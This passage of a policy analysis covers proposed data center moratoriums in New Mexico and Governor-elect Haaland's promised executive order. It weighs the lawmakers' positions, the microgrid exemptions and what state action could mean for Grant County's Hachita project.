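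The sponsors had not settled on a length by August and were still holding meetings on how to define a data center. In early December, lawmakers were still working on the length and the rules that would follow, according to Gentin and Bates. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers expected to draw more than 20 megawatts, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. A similar threshold in New Mexico would easily cover the Hachita project.

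Gov. Kathy Hochul of New York issued a narrower executive order in July instead of signing that bill. The order halted discretionary environmental approvals for one year. It was the first statewide data center moratorium, and her staff said she chose an order because it was the fastest route, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Maine's legislature had also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

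A veto is much less likely in New Mexico. Deb Haaland, a Democrat and former U.S. interior secretary, won the November election for governor (KSFR, *New Mexico Gov. Lujan Grisham, Gov.-elect Haaland begin transfer of power*, 2026). ICT's *New Mexico Dem governor nominee Haaland announces data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that she promised during the campaign to sign an executive order immediately upon taking office, pausing all new large-scale data center proposals while lawmakers wrote the rules. It also reports that she defended taking money from a data center company.

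Haaland wants the legislature to ban non-disclosure agreements and require developers to build their own renewable power, use closed-loop cooling and follow the state's clean-energy goals. Other conditions would cover light pollution, noise, union jobs for New Mexicans and decommissioning bonds. A company would have to exceed these standards to qualify for state business incentives.

Granite could meet some of these conditions fairly easily. It has described a large solar array for Hachita and offered a decommissioning bond in Colorado. The gas generators would be harder to reconcile with the clean-energy goals, depending on how often they run. A limit on total water use would protect the Hachita Basin more than a closed-loop requirement, because a closed-loop system can still depend on a cooling tower.

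U.S. Rep. Teresa Leger Fernández also backs a pause. She wants companies to prove first that they can protect water, keep costs off household electricity bills and bring local jobs (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Rep. Teresa Leger Fernández wants New Mexico to hit pause*). She has no vote in the state legislature, but her backing suggests that support for a pause has spread well beyond the counties with a project nearby.

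At the August hearing, Republican Rep. Joshua Hernandez of Rio Rancho argued that society needs data centers and that a moratorium only decides whether they go to New Mexico or somewhere else. He preferred a framework with clear limits on water use and requirements for transparency, according to KRWG's *Data center moratorium may come up in the next legislative session*. The sponsors ultimately want something similar, so the two sides disagree mostly over whether developers should be able to start projects while the state writes the framework. Jupiter's quick approval supports the sponsors' case for making developers wait.

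Sen. Jay Block, also of Rio Rancho, asked whether the sponsors had analyzed how much investment, construction work and tax revenue the state would lose. They had not, but said they would do any necessary analysis before the session. The question is fair, and the answer will depend heavily on how many of the proposed projects would have gone ahead without a pause. Green Data shows why not every announced project should be counted as a lost investment.

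Energy officials made a more specific case for data centers in July, when they told lawmakers that attracting them could modernize the state's outdated grid and help the state meet its renewable energy goals (Bowling, 2026, *Data centers could modernize NM's electric grid, energy leaders say*). This could well be true of a data center that buys power from a utility and pays for new lines. It is less persuasive for Jupiter or the Hachita project, since a company that makes its own electricity has less reason to pay for the grid.

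The sponsors also plan a bill about on-site power. Lara Cadena says a 2025 amendment on microgrids, which are small, self-contained power systems, lets data centers generate their own electricity without following the Energy Transition Act, a 2019 law that requires New Mexico's utilities to move to carbon-free power. A bill to tighten oversight of microgrids passed the state Senate in 2026 but never got a vote in the House, News From The States reported. For Hachita, closing the exemption could matter more than the temporary moratorium, because a permanent rule on carbon could force Granite to rely much more on solar power and batteries.

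The 60-day session begins on January 19, 2027, according to *NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation* (Johnson, 2026). Most New Mexico laws take effect 90 days after a session ends, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to make them effective immediately. A statewide moratorium might not begin until June, when Grant County's would have only about five months left. Haaland's order could cover the gap.

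State action would help Grant County most with the approvals it doesn't control. The county's moratorium leaves Granite free to pursue its air permit and water rights, but the new governor will oversee the agencies that decide on both. An order telling those agencies to hold data center applications would cover both, although Granite could object that state rules set deadlines for air permit decisions. A state law would be legally safer, and it could also settle whether a pause covers private projects on state land.

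A statewide moratorium could also outlast the county's, so the commissioners would not have to extend theirs and defend the extension in court. But they would still need to write local rules. The state may set standards for water and emissions without deciding how far a data center should be from the Continental Divide Trail, or how dark the sky should stay for the observatories across the county line. If the final bill prevents counties from going further than the state, Grant County could lose the chance to decide those things, so its commissioners have good reason to tell legislators what they want before the session starts.
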